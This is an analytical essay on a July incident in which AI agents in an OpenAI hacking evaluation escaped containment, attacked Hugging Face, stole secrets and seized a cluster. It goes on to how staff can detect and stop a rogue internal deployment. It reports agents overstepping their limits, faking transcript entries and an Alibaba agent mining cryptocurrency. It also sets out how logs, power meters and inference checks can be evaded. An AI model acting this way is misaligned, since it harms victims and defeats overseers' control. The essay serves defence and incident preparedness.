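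On 29 July, six days after the family had supposedly been shut down and ten days after the alert, staff found another checkpoint from the family still in use, with little traffic, and shut it down. It was apparently an authorised use that the first search had missed, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that anybody had hidden it. A company that can overlook a model it started itself should expect more trouble finding one that is trying to stay hidden.

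Training was the last thing to slow down. OpenAI says that the response delayed its frontier training runs, at significant cost to its research.

### What remains unexplained

OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue. They may have regarded attacks on nearby systems as normal for a test of hacking ability, lacked the authority to stop expensive research, or underestimated the agents. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. OpenAI also doesn't report whom the late-May team told.

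There is a larger gap between 13 and 19 July, and no published account describes how the agents spent those days before they took the cluster. OpenAI says that agents were targeting its internal networks during this period, but the technical report's timeline has no entry between 09:16 on 13 July and the alert six days later. Wijk and colleagues noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board after 13 July, but those events were outside the dates they had agreed with OpenAI.

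At around 01:30 on 12 July, a week before OpenAI knew that it had a problem, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone by then or soon after. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI's published timeline doesn't mention it. The stoppage looks like an accident, and the attack might have gone considerably further without it.

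At 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, someone or something deleted jobs and storage that agents had created in the cluster. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this was staff intervening earlier than the rest of the timeline suggests or agents removing evidence.

OpenAI also leaves unclear whether the model family it locked down included the relative of Astra that regained administrator access on 19 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, a report for Fortune, that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents and did not respond when she asked about them.

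The METR and Redwood investigation could not settle most of these questions because OpenAI had asked for something narrower. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which is probably why Forlini gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. The investigators answered seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI did not ask them to assess the takeover of its infrastructure, the extent of the security breach, the safeguards, or its own investigation and repairs. Checking the claims in OpenAI's technical report was also out of scope, and the investigators had not seen the report before it came out.

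Within those limits, the investigators had a lot of access, including six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, which it needed because nobody could have read that many transcripts in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, and the investigators warn that it made mistakes and that they could not rule out that it deceived them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the investigators state that a note marks every removal important to their conclusions.

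A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an accident. This seems a fair criticism of the arrangement as a check on OpenAI's response. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had brought it in to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers.

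The two reports also appear to conflict on whether agents falsified logs. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that agents had faked part of the transcript, so that it showed one command while the machine ran another. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both could be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report explains the difference.

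### Was it a rogue internal deployment?

OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, and so did one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Judging by the published account, the incident came close to being a rogue internal deployment but wasn't one.

OpenAI had started the runs and knew they existed. It does not report that any agent launched another copy of a model or secretly set up its own program to query one. It describes the captured cluster as supporting its virtual machines, which suggests that the cluster ran the agents' code and not the models themselves. But OpenAI never expressly rules out a hidden copy or describes searching for one. The conclusion that there was none relies on the absence of any mention in two fairly detailed reports, which contain almost nothing about 13 to 19 July.

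The incident doesn't meet Anthropic's definition, which requires the model to launch an unmonitored instance of itself. It doesn't fit METR's definition well either, because people had permitted the agents to run, though not to organise joint projects among themselves.

Redwood's definition is harder to apply. The agents evaded the isolation that should have contained them, but they didn't evade OpenAI's usual classifiers and reasoning monitors, because OpenAI had chosen to run the evaluation without them. Shlegeris doesn't consider one failed measure enough, and OpenAI's security monitoring still worked well enough to raise the final alert. His test is whether the architecture changed. For most of July, the agents were still in OpenAI's ordinary agent loop. By the late afternoon of 19 July, they controlled a cluster underneath that loop and had replaced parts of the evaluation infrastructure,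 so it is less clear whether the architecture was still the same.

The important difference for recovery is that OpenAI could stop these agents by ending a known evaluation, ExploitGym. A hidden copy of the model would not have been part of that evaluation and could have kept running after 17:37. With administrator control of a cluster and hundreds of stolen secrets, the agents had much of the access needed to try to start such a copy, but nothing in the published evidence suggests that they wanted to. They were preoccupied with passing a test and hardly tried to stay in the cluster, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers.

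## What could staff still see if the cluster's own logs cannot be trusted?

Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, an intruder that wanted to stay hidden would have good reason to change the records. With administrator control of a machine, it could usually change whatever that machine reports. A record is therefore useful evidence only if the intruder could not have altered it from the layer it compromised.

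Staff have to apply this test to the whole path from the measurement to their screens. Even if an intruder has no access to a power meter, staff who read it on a dashboard running in the compromised cluster are still trusting the cluster. They would need to read the meter itself, or send its data to a machine that the intruder can't administer.

### From application logs to bills

Records from a cluster's lower layers are generally harder to falsify, but staff can learn less from them about what was happening.

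The inference and scaffold services keep the most detailed records. Their application logs contain the text sent to the model, its replies, the actions it proposed and the monitor's decisions. If the services haven't been compromised, staff can use these logs to see what an agent was trying to do. But the logs only cover requests that pass through those services, so a complete rogue instance with its own weights and GPUs would not appear in them. An intruder that controlled a service could also write anything in its log.

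The scheduler's job records show who submitted each job, which machines it used, and when it started and ended. Staff can search these records for jobs that nobody recognises. The records don't include programs that someone started directly on a machine, and they don't show what an approved job did with its GPUs. An intruder that has taken over the control plane can also delete its own jobs from the records.

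Host records cover the processes, logins, files and network connections on one machine, so they can reveal a program that never went through the scheduler. A program confined to a container normally can't alter the records that the host keeps outside it, but an intruder with administrator control of the host can. Such an intruder can also falsify the GPU's readings of power and activity, because software on the host collects and reports them.

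Network switches are separate devices, often with their own administrators. Switches count the data passing through each port and can record which machines exchanged it. Staff could use these records to notice a supposedly idle machine downloading a terabyte from the server that stores the weights. They could not read encrypted traffic, and the records would not cover work that stayed inside one machine.

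Out-of-band controllers report whether a machine is on, when it last restarted, how hot it is and how much power it draws. They keep reporting even if the operating system is compromised, but they can't identify which program is using the power. Staff should check how independent the controllers are from the operating system, because on many servers an administrator of that system can change the controller's settings.

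Power meters on racks and building feeds are outside the servers. They show how much electricity the equipment uses, but not what for.

Cloud providers and electricity companies measure usage themselves, so their bills can reveal rented machines, storage or outgoing data that are missing from the developer's inventory. But bills may arrive weeks late, and a rented machine usually costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The cloud provider may have more detailed records, if its contract with the developer allows it to look at them.

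### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

A company can keep detailed records out of an intruder's reach by copying them, as they are made, to log machines with separate administrators and accounts. This only helps if no password or key from the cluster also works on the log machines.

Those machines can use write-once storage, which accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones before a set date, even for an administrator. They can also use a hash chain, which makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find another text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

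fingerprint 500 = hash(entry 500, fingerprint 499)

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the log machine could recalculate all of these fingerprints to hide the change. To catch this, staff regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate place, even a sheet of paper, and later check that the log still matches the copy.

Both techniques protect entries that arrived before the intruder took control, but they don't ensure that new entries are true. A compromised host can send false entries, which the log machine will preserve, or leave out events while still sending the routine messages that make it look healthy. OpenAI had reason to worry about this after its agents obtained the sensor credentials.

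Delays in sending records off a host also leave a gap. If the host sends them every five minutes, an intruder may be able to alter the last five minutes of records before they are sent. At roughly 360 actions an hour, one agent could take 30 actions in that time. The protected entries may still include the intruder's first steps, which could help staff decide from what time to distrust the host.

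### Comparing records

Staff can learn more by comparing records that an intruder would have to falsify separately. In an invented example, staff check one machine with eight GPUs for the hour from 02:00 to 03:00. Each GPU draws 600 watts more when busy than when idle.

| Record | What staff find |
|---|---|
| Application log | No requests from this machine |
| Scheduler accounts | No job on this machine |
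| Host records | All eight GPUs idle |
| Network switch | 900 gigabytes received from the weight store at 02:04 |
| Out-of-band controller | Power use 4.8 kilowatts above idle from 02:10 |
| Rack power meter | 4.8 kilowatts more than the listed jobs should need |
| Cloud bill | No change, because the company rents the machine by the month |

Three records suggest that the machine was idle, and three that it was working. An intruder with control of the host and the control plane could have falsified the host records and the scheduler accounts, and a complete rogue instance wouldn't appear in the application log anyway. To fake the other three readings, the intruder would have had to tamper with a switch, a controller and a meter so that they agreed. It is more likely that the machine did eight GPUs' worth of work that the scheduler didn't list.

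This doesn't prove that an AI was running there. A hardware engineer might have been testing the GPUs with a copy of the model, or the inventory might list the wrong switch port and meter for the machine. Staff would have to ask the engineers, preferably in person or by phone.

The comparison also depends on accurate clocks. Grid'5000, a French research computing platform, synchronises external power meters with energy readings from inside its processors, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). The paper also reports that running 100,000 GPUs generates terabytes of measurements a day, so a company would need to automate most of the comparison.

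*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers linked to Alibaba had to do a comparison like this while training ROME, an open-source agent model. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated the violations as a conventional security incident, perhaps a badly configured control on outgoing traffic or an outside hacker. But they recurred at irregular times in several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the actions that had caused it. These actions were not part of any task it had been given. The agent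 had diverted GPUs to mining and, in one case, opened a remote connection to an outside address.

The team needed both the firewall records and the training records, because the firewall could identify the servers but not the agent, and the training records had not raised any alarm. The researchers could rely on the training records because, as far as they report, the agent had not altered them. If it had, the firewall would still have led them to the right servers, but they might have kept looking for a human hacker. *Let It Flow* doesn't specify how much GPU time the mining used or how long the team took to find the cause.

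### How much a power meter can reveal

A power meter's usefulness depends on how many GPUs it covers. Suppose a site has 20,000 GPUs that each draw 700 watts when busy and 100 watts when idle. When nearly all are busy, they draw about 14 megawatts, and a 1% error in the site's meter is 140 kilowatts. An idle GPU that starts work adds only 600 watts, so the error could hide about 233 GPUs starting work. The table compares this with a meter on a single rack of 72 GPUs.

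| What the meter covers | Approved load | GPU power | 1% error | Busy GPUs the error could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, 20,000 GPUs | Nearly all busy | 14 MW | 140 kW | 233 |
| Site, 20,000 GPUs | All idle | 2 MW | 20 kW | 33 |
| Rack, 72 GPUs | Nearly all busy | 50.4 kW | 504 W | 0.84 |
| Rack, 72 GPUs | All idle | 7.2 kW | 72 W | 0.12 |

The ten GPUs in Shlegeris's example would draw less power than the site meter's margin of error, even if everything else were idle. In a single rack, they would add 6 kilowatts, which staff could easily notice. Spread over ten busy racks, they would add 600 watts to each, barely more than the possible error for a rack.

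Real meters also measure the power used by processors, fans and sometimes cooling, so staff need a good estimate of how much the approved work should draw. Even an idle GPU's power draw varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 62.9 and 96.2 watts on an idle Nvidia A100. Across 72 idle GPUs, that much variation could add up to 2.4 kilowatts, as much as four busy GPUs add in the example. The highest reading came just after heavy work, and the draw fell to 76.5 watts over the next four measurements, so staff could reduce this uncertainty by waiting for the machines to settle.

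### Unauthorised work inside an authorised job

Even with a perfect power meter on every GPU, staff would have trouble detecting a rogue agent that runs inside an approved job, as ROME's mining did. If they expect a GPU to be busy, a reading of about 700 watts will look normal, whatever the GPU is computing.

Even a perfect, trusted energy meter could miss hidden computation. Kimpson and colleagues investigated how much work an adversary could hide if it controlled everything behind such a meter. They found that one arithmetic operation on the A100 used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly depending on the format in which the chip stores its numbers. Among operations on 16-bit numbers, the range was still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the values being multiplied. An adversary can do the approved work with as little energy as possible and use the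 energy it saves for hidden work, so the total stays within what the approved work alone might have used.

The hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the approved work leaves free. Let *h* be the fraction of the machine's capacity that the approved 16-bit work uses. With the paper's measurements, the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of the same capacity, is the smaller of these two limits:

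- Energy limit: 2.14*h* + 0.26
- Time limit: 2(1 − *h*)

The 2.14 is the difference in energy use between the most and least energy-intensive 16-bit operations, 1.09 picojoules, divided by the 0.51 picojoules that a hidden 8-bit operation uses. The 0.26 comes from the uncertainty about idle power. The time limit contains a 2 because the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. More approved work lets the adversary conceal more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work, and the two limits meet when *h* is about 0.42. At that point, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in its declared format.

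That figure is an upper limit, and probably too high, because it assumes that the adversary gets the best value of every quantity at once. The low-energy hidden operations also multiplied only zeros, which would be useless for running a model. The researchers also constructed a schedule that matches the energy of an honest run, and it could hide at least 0.41, which is still a lot.

In the most restricted case considered, the ceiling fell to 5.9%, partly because the inspector could rerun the approved work under known operating conditions. A developer's own staff are better placed to do that than an outside inspector, because they have the code and can use a machine they trust. But the measurements come from a single chip. If the same percentage carried over to a cluster of 20,000 GPUs, it would equal the full capacity of about 1,180 of them.

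### Telling workloads apart from outside

The pattern of a machine's power use can reveal more than the total. Most research on this is meant to help inspectors verify agreements that restrict AI training, so it focuses on detecting whether a machine is training a model.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected these once a second during training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained their classifier to recognise these disguises. They also tested it on disguises left out of its training data to see how well it recognised new ones.

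Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 instead of relying on the GPU's own readings. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's weights, when the GPU is quieter than during the rest of training.

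Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training across many chips in a whole site's power use. About once a second, the chips finish a burst of computation and exchange results, which takes less power than computing. This rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, so the researchers used a method that tracks the drift.

| Study | Data | Main result | Disguised training |
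|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy at separating training from other work | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one GPU | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% caught for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
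| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site power | At least 96% of undisguised training runs caught, with 1% false alarms | Strongest disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs were caught within a day |

Even with these accuracies, checking a large cluster would produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari report that 3.06% of the non-training samples set off a false alarm. At that rate, a single check of 20,000 GPUs all running inference would produce about 600.

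Their method also fails if an intruder can forge the GPU's readings. They say it would need signed data, a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, and attestation of the monitoring software. Attestation is a cryptographic proof, anchored in hardware, of which software a machine has started. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, suitable tamper-resistant counters and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes timing and memory measurements that don't depend on trusted hardware, but they don't provide a cryptographic guarantee.

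An external probe doesn't rely on counters that could be forged, but someone has to install and protect it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier's accuracy fell only slightly when they kept one sample in every 256, which suggests that a much slower and perhaps cheaper sensor might be enough. They haven't shown that the classifier works on other types of GPU.

A site power meter is easier to install. It needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. But this method has been tested only in simulation, other repetitive work can cause false alarms, and a large enough battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm in power use that reveals training. The smallest training run that Kimpson and colleagues tested used 20% of the AI workload's peak power, while ten GPUs out of 20,000 would use about 0.05%.

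The bigger problem is that a rogue agent mainly needs to run an existing model (inference), which doesn't produce the training rhythm. A test that only separates training from everything else therefore groups a rogue agent with ordinary chatbots and mining programs. A classifier that also recognises inference could help if the scheduler lists a machine as idle or as training a model. If the machine is supposed to be running inference anyway, staff can't tell from the type of work who is using it.

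### Checking what an inference server produced

When the approved work is inference, staff can check the outputs directly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for an inference server that an attacker controls completely. The attacker might hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing slightly different words.

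In this design, every answer leaves through a separate gateway, which logs the input, output, model version and seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices as it picks each token). An isolated server then reruns the same model on a random sample of these records, using the same inputs and seeds. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again token by token.

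An honest server should produce nearly the same tokens, though small rounding differences between runs occasionally change one. The researchers therefore estimate how likely each token was to come from an honest run and flag those that are too unlikely. To avoid detection, an attacker can hide information only within the small differences that honest runs also produce.

They tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity to carry hidden information. At a company that sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a later paper that also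 replays answers on a trusted server, points out that a company can monitor and limit this channel but can't close it, because an inference server has to return tokens to its users.

For their method to work, Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log is complete and tamper-evident, the verification server is sound, the attacker can't predict which answers staff will check, and no data leaves by another route. An intruder that controls the gateway can make the log incomplete by leaving out its own requests.

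The check would be most useful against a rogue internal deployment that had altered the inference service. It would not catch an unauthorised client that sends ordinary queries to an unaltered server, because the server would answer correctly and the replay would match. Staff might still find those queries in the gateway's log, provided that internal requests go through the gateway too. A complete rogue instance would not use the gateway, so staff would have to look for it in the records of the switches, the out-of-band controllers and the rack meters.

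## What could staff still do to stop it?

Suppose staff conclude from a rack's power meter that some machines are doing work nobody ordered. Staff could end a single program, cut power to the whole site, or do something in between. Narrower actions interrupt less of the company's legitimate work, but they usually rely on more software that an intruder might control.

### Six actions, from narrowest to widest

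The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared for each action.

| Action | What it depends on | How fast it works | What it destroys | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a process | An uncompromised operating system on that machine | Seconds | The program's memory and unsaved work | Its files and credentials, other copies, any setting that restarts it |
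| Cancel a job | The scheduler, the control plane and the host of every node involved | Seconds to minutes | Results since the job last saved its progress | Programs that never went through the scheduler; the account that submitted the job |
| Revoke credentials | The identity service, the secrets store and every service that checks credentials | Minutes to hours, because some tokens work until they expire | Access for legitimate programs that share the credentials | Programs already running; stolen credentials that staff don't know about |
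| Isolate a network segment | Switches or firewalls that the intruder can't administer | Minutes | Jobs that need machines on both sides | Everything running inside the segment, with its data and any weights stored there |
| Switch machines off through out-of-band management | The management network, the controllers and their passwords | Seconds for one machine, minutes for thousands with a tested script | Everything in memory, including evidence | Disks, firmware, valid credentials, all other machines |
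| Cut power to a hall or site | Someone who can reach and operate the right breakers | Seconds at the breaker, possibly hours to get there | Everything in memory throughout the hall, perhaps some hardware | Disks, firmware, valid credentials, anything running elsewhere |

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes a shorter checklist for responders: revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing job queues, taking snapshots and keeping the logs. Freezing a queue stops new jobs from starting but doesn't end the ones already running.

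Narrow actions, such as canceling a job, fail first because they rely on the control plane and the host. To cancel a job, an engineer logs in through the identity service and sends a command to the control plane, which passes it to a program on the node. That program asks the host's operating system to end the job's processes, then reports that the job is over. An intruder who controls any of these steps could drop the command and send back a false confirmation.

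A control plane can also undo the engineer's work by operating normally. Kubernetes keeps a record of what should be running and starts a replacement for anything that stops. If an intruder has added its own program to that record, stopping the program on one machine may cause Kubernetes to start it on another. Revoking credentials has a similar weakness, because anyone with a signing key like the one OpenAI's agents stole in July can issue new credentials faster than staff can revoke old ones.

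How broad the response must be depends on what the intruder controls. If it has only started an unauthorised job on machines that otherwise work as intended, staff can stop it by cancelling the job. If it has administrator control of the cluster, network isolation is probably the narrowest action staff can rely on. If it controls the company-wide identity service, and the switches and out-of-band controllers accept the same company logins, it could block both actions and even switch off the machines that responders are working from. Staff would then need to cut the power at the breakers.

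*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an analysis of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that nothing should cross an authorised boundary without an independently enforced decision. By that standard, staff can isolate a compromised host by disabling its port on a separately administered switch, but not by using a firewall that runs on the host, because the intruder can change the firewall's rules.

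If the rogue deployment is a client that queries the company's inference service, staff can also turn off that service without finding the client. The agent then can't choose any new actions, though scripts it has already started will keep running. Turning off the service stops every legitimate agent that uses it too, and has no effect on a complete rogue instance with its own copy of the weights.

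Whatever staff do, they should check the result with a measurement that doesn't depend on the systems they used to do it. If the controllers in a rack of 72 GPUs report that every machine is off, but the rack's power meter still reads several kilowatts, something is still running.

### What a power cut achieves

Staff can stop every program on the cluster, including any that nobody has found, by cutting power to the machines. Data centres have batteries, and usually generators, to keep machines running when the public supply fails, so disconnecting the site from the grid might just start the generators. Staff have to open the breakers between the backup equipment and the machines.

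Cutting the power leaves the intruder's files and the model's weights on disk. Many servers start automatically when power returns. Their operating systems then launch the programs on a start-up list, and the control plane resumes the jobs in its records. If the intruder has added a program to the list or the records, staff would restart it by turning the power back on.

Cutting power at one site doesn't invalidate stolen passwords or affect machines elsewhere. Switching off a research cluster, for example, wouldn't have cancelled the cloud service tokens that OpenAI's agents stole in July. An intruder with access to a company's cloud account might also have rented machines in another city.

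Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a threat from removing it, which he calls threat neutralisation. If people relax containment before removing the threat, he writes, they return to the conditions they started with. He also warns that an AI working against its operators might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. So staff should keep the machines off, or at least disconnected, until they can restart them from a known-good state.

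Cutting the power also erases evidence in the machines' memory, which may include the intruder's running program, the keys it was using and the text its agents were working from. If there is time, staff can first copy the memory of a few machines or save snapshots of virtual machines. But copies made by a compromised host may be incomplete or false, and the intruder can keep working while staff make them.

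### Stop at once, or watch first?

Security teams often watch an intruder before they act, because blocking one stolen account alerts it. If it has other accounts, it can switch to those, hide more carefully or destroy evidence. Responders therefore try to find every way the intruder can get in before closing them all at once.

OpenAI's first clean-up in July supports this reasoning, because responders closed the route they knew about and agents were back on the internet within two days. A hasty response can also target the wrong culprit. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* warns that when responders use AI to investigate, they can fix the wrong thing if the cause is misidentified. People make this mistake too. ROME's developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside hacker.

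Watching works only if staff find the intruder's footholds faster than it creates new ones. A foothold here is any program, account or credential through which the intruder could act. If the intruder has *N* footholds, staff find *d* per hour and the intruder adds *g* per hour, then:

hours until staff have a complete list = *N* / (*d* − *g*)

Suppose there are 40 footholds and staff find ten an hour. If the intruder adds two an hour, staff will have found them all after five hours. If it adds eight an hour, they need 20 hours, and if it adds ten or more, they never finish.

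With AI agents, *g* could be large. At the rough rate used earlier, 100 agents take 36,000 actions in an hour. A human hacker who entered one command a minute, eight hours a day, would need 75 days to enter that many. The agents couldn't do 75 days' worth of work in an hour if each step depended on the last, but they could easily split up a search of many machines.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents obtained service credentials and spread to several of the company's clusters in a single weekend, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which cites Hugging Face's own report. If staff had noticed the first compromised server on Friday and decided to watch until Monday, they would have faced a much larger intrusion.

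Staff also have less to learn from watching an AI than from watching a human hacker, because they can run the same model again on an isolated network. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* did something similar with 70 agents in separate containers on an offline network, though they were based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a different model from those in the July incident. Each agent had a task it couldn't finish because its decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent by mistake. The agents asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, which was also how the July incident began.

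An experiment like this can help staff learn how a model tends to behave, but they still have to investigate the original machines to find the accounts and files that a particular group of agents left behind.

Network isolation allows staff to do this without giving the intruder more time to spread. In the example, if isolation reduced *g* to zero, staff would have the complete list in four hours, and the machines' memory would still be intact. The intruder would probably notice and could delete files inside the segment, so staff need copies of the logs elsewhere and should be ready to switch the machines off. Against an intruder working at machine speed, isolation is usually better than watching with the network open. Watching makes more sense if staff already know that the intruder can't reach anything valuable and someone can cut it off within seconds.

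Gruetzemacher would match the response to the kind of incident. If people lose control by accident, for instance because many agents interact too fast for anyone to oversee, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions set up in advance, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If an AI is deliberately resisting, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, because the AI will adapt to whatever people do. These start with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, move on to shutting down networks and cutting off compute, and at the extreme include shutting down critical infrastructure.

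His framework is for catastrophes, and many of its measures go far beyond one company's cluster. Inside a company, the distinction would be hard to apply in the first hour because staff wouldn't know the agent's motive. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, but the theft of 956 secrets would look much the same if they had been preparing to resist a shutdown. Escalating in small steps also warns an adversary at each step and gives it some time to react.

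An automatic breaker could, for example, disconnect a segment whenever one job reads more than a certain number of secrets, without waiting for anyone to work out the motive. That would help in incidents which, as Gruetzemacher notes, might unfold faster than people can make decisions. But the breaker has to use records that the intruder can't alter, and it will sometimes stop legitimate work.

### How Facebook locked itself out

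Isolating a network in a hurry can also lock out the people trying to fix it. Facebook did this by accident on 4 October 2021. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that a command run during routine maintenance was meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres, but instead took down every connection in it. A tool meant to block such mistakes failed because of a bug.

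The failure then spread to the systems that engineers would normally have used to repair it. Facebook's smaller sites ran its DNS servers, which translate names such as "facebook.com" into the numerical addresses that computers use. These servers stop advertising their addresses to the internet if they can't reach the data centres, so other computers couldn't find them even though they were still working. Without them, many of Facebook's internal tools broke. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the out-of-band network was down too.

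Facebook had to send engineers to its data centers, which it had deliberately made hard to enter. It had also made the equipment inside hard to modify, even for someone with physical access. The engineers lost more time activating the secure access procedures before they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone.

Data Center Dynamics reports in *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* that the outage lasted seven hours and that employees were locked out of their offices and couldn't use the company's Facebook-based security login. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites news reports that staff also lost their internal communication tools and that engineers could not get into the data centres. Facebook's account describes entry as slow rather than impossible, and engineers did eventually get in.

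Facebook thought that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is a reasonable judgement for an outage, where delay mainly means that people can't use the service for longer. An AI company would have to weigh the delay differently, because a rogue deployment could keep working while engineers waited to get into the data center.

### What staff need to prepare

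After the outage, network engineers exchanged advice on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list. Mauch (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, recommended saving colleagues' numbers in a mobile phone, printing an emergency contact sheet and testing a backup system for conference calls. He also noted that most out-of-band systems run over the internet. An AI company should therefore check which cables, name servers and logins its out-of-band network uses, and give that network a separate connection if it shares these with the cluster.

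Separate communications matter even more during an intrusion than during an outage. Staff at Facebook only had to worry that messages wouldn't arrive, but an intruder that controls the company's accounts might read the responders' plans or send instructions in a colleague's name. Responders need phones and accounts that don't depend on the company login, and a way to confirm one another's identity, such as meeting in person.

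Shultz (2021), replying to Mauch, recommended keeping physical keys for every room with electronic access control, in a place that the same system doesn't lock. He also advised against door systems that need an internet connection. A malicious employee could use the keys to get at the machines, so the company has to guard the keys and record who takes them.

Staff also have to practise. Facebook formed a team called Project Storm after a major storm made its engineers wonder what would happen if they lost an entire data centre, according to Data Center Knowledge (2016). The team's large drills usually involved all the engineers and much of the rest of the company.

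This practice helped Facebook in 2021, mainly with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring it suddenly could have endangered everything from electrical systems to caches (stores of frequently used data). Engineers had rehearsed bringing the load back gradually, and services returned without another widespread failure. But they had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone, the failure that had cut them off from their tools and data centres.

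A useful drill would begin with the company login switched off. Staff would have to phone each other, open the doors with keys, and find the right breakers on a printed plan. Dehghantanha includes the time it takes to contain an attack among his measures of security for AI agents, and a drill would let a company measure that time before a real incident. Not every drill has to cut power to the whole site, but each should cut power to at least one rack or hall, because the breaker plan may be out of date.

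### What a full stop costs

A company that stops all 100,000 of its GPUs for a day loses 2.4 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that costs $6 million, or $250,000 an hour.

The price of $2.50 is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices from October, one for completed rentals and one for advertised rates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives a lower price for companies that commit to a year. The newer B200 costs $3.68 in an index that the same firm describes in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

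| Rental price | Per GPU-hour | 100,000 GPUs for one day |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $5.6 million |
| Round figure | $2.50 | $6.0 million |
| H100, completed rentals, 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | $6.6 million |
| H100, median advertised price, 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | $8.5 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index | $3.68 | $8.8 million |

A company that owns its GPUs wouldn't be billed this amount, but the rental price is a reasonable estimate of what a day's use of them is worth. The company would also save about $134,000 in electricity, roughly 2% of the $6 million, if each GPU would have drawn 700 watts and electricity costs an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

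The $6 million leaves out several costs that could easily be larger:

- Training runs lose all progress since their last checkpoint. If that was three hours ago on every machine, the company has to repeat $750,000 worth of work.
- Restarting takes time. Every extra day that staff spend checking and rebuilding machines costs another $6 million.
- If the cluster also serves customers, the company loses revenue and may owe refunds.
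- Some hardware may fail when the power goes off or comes back.
- Researchers have less to do, and training runs finish later, as at OpenAI after the July incident.

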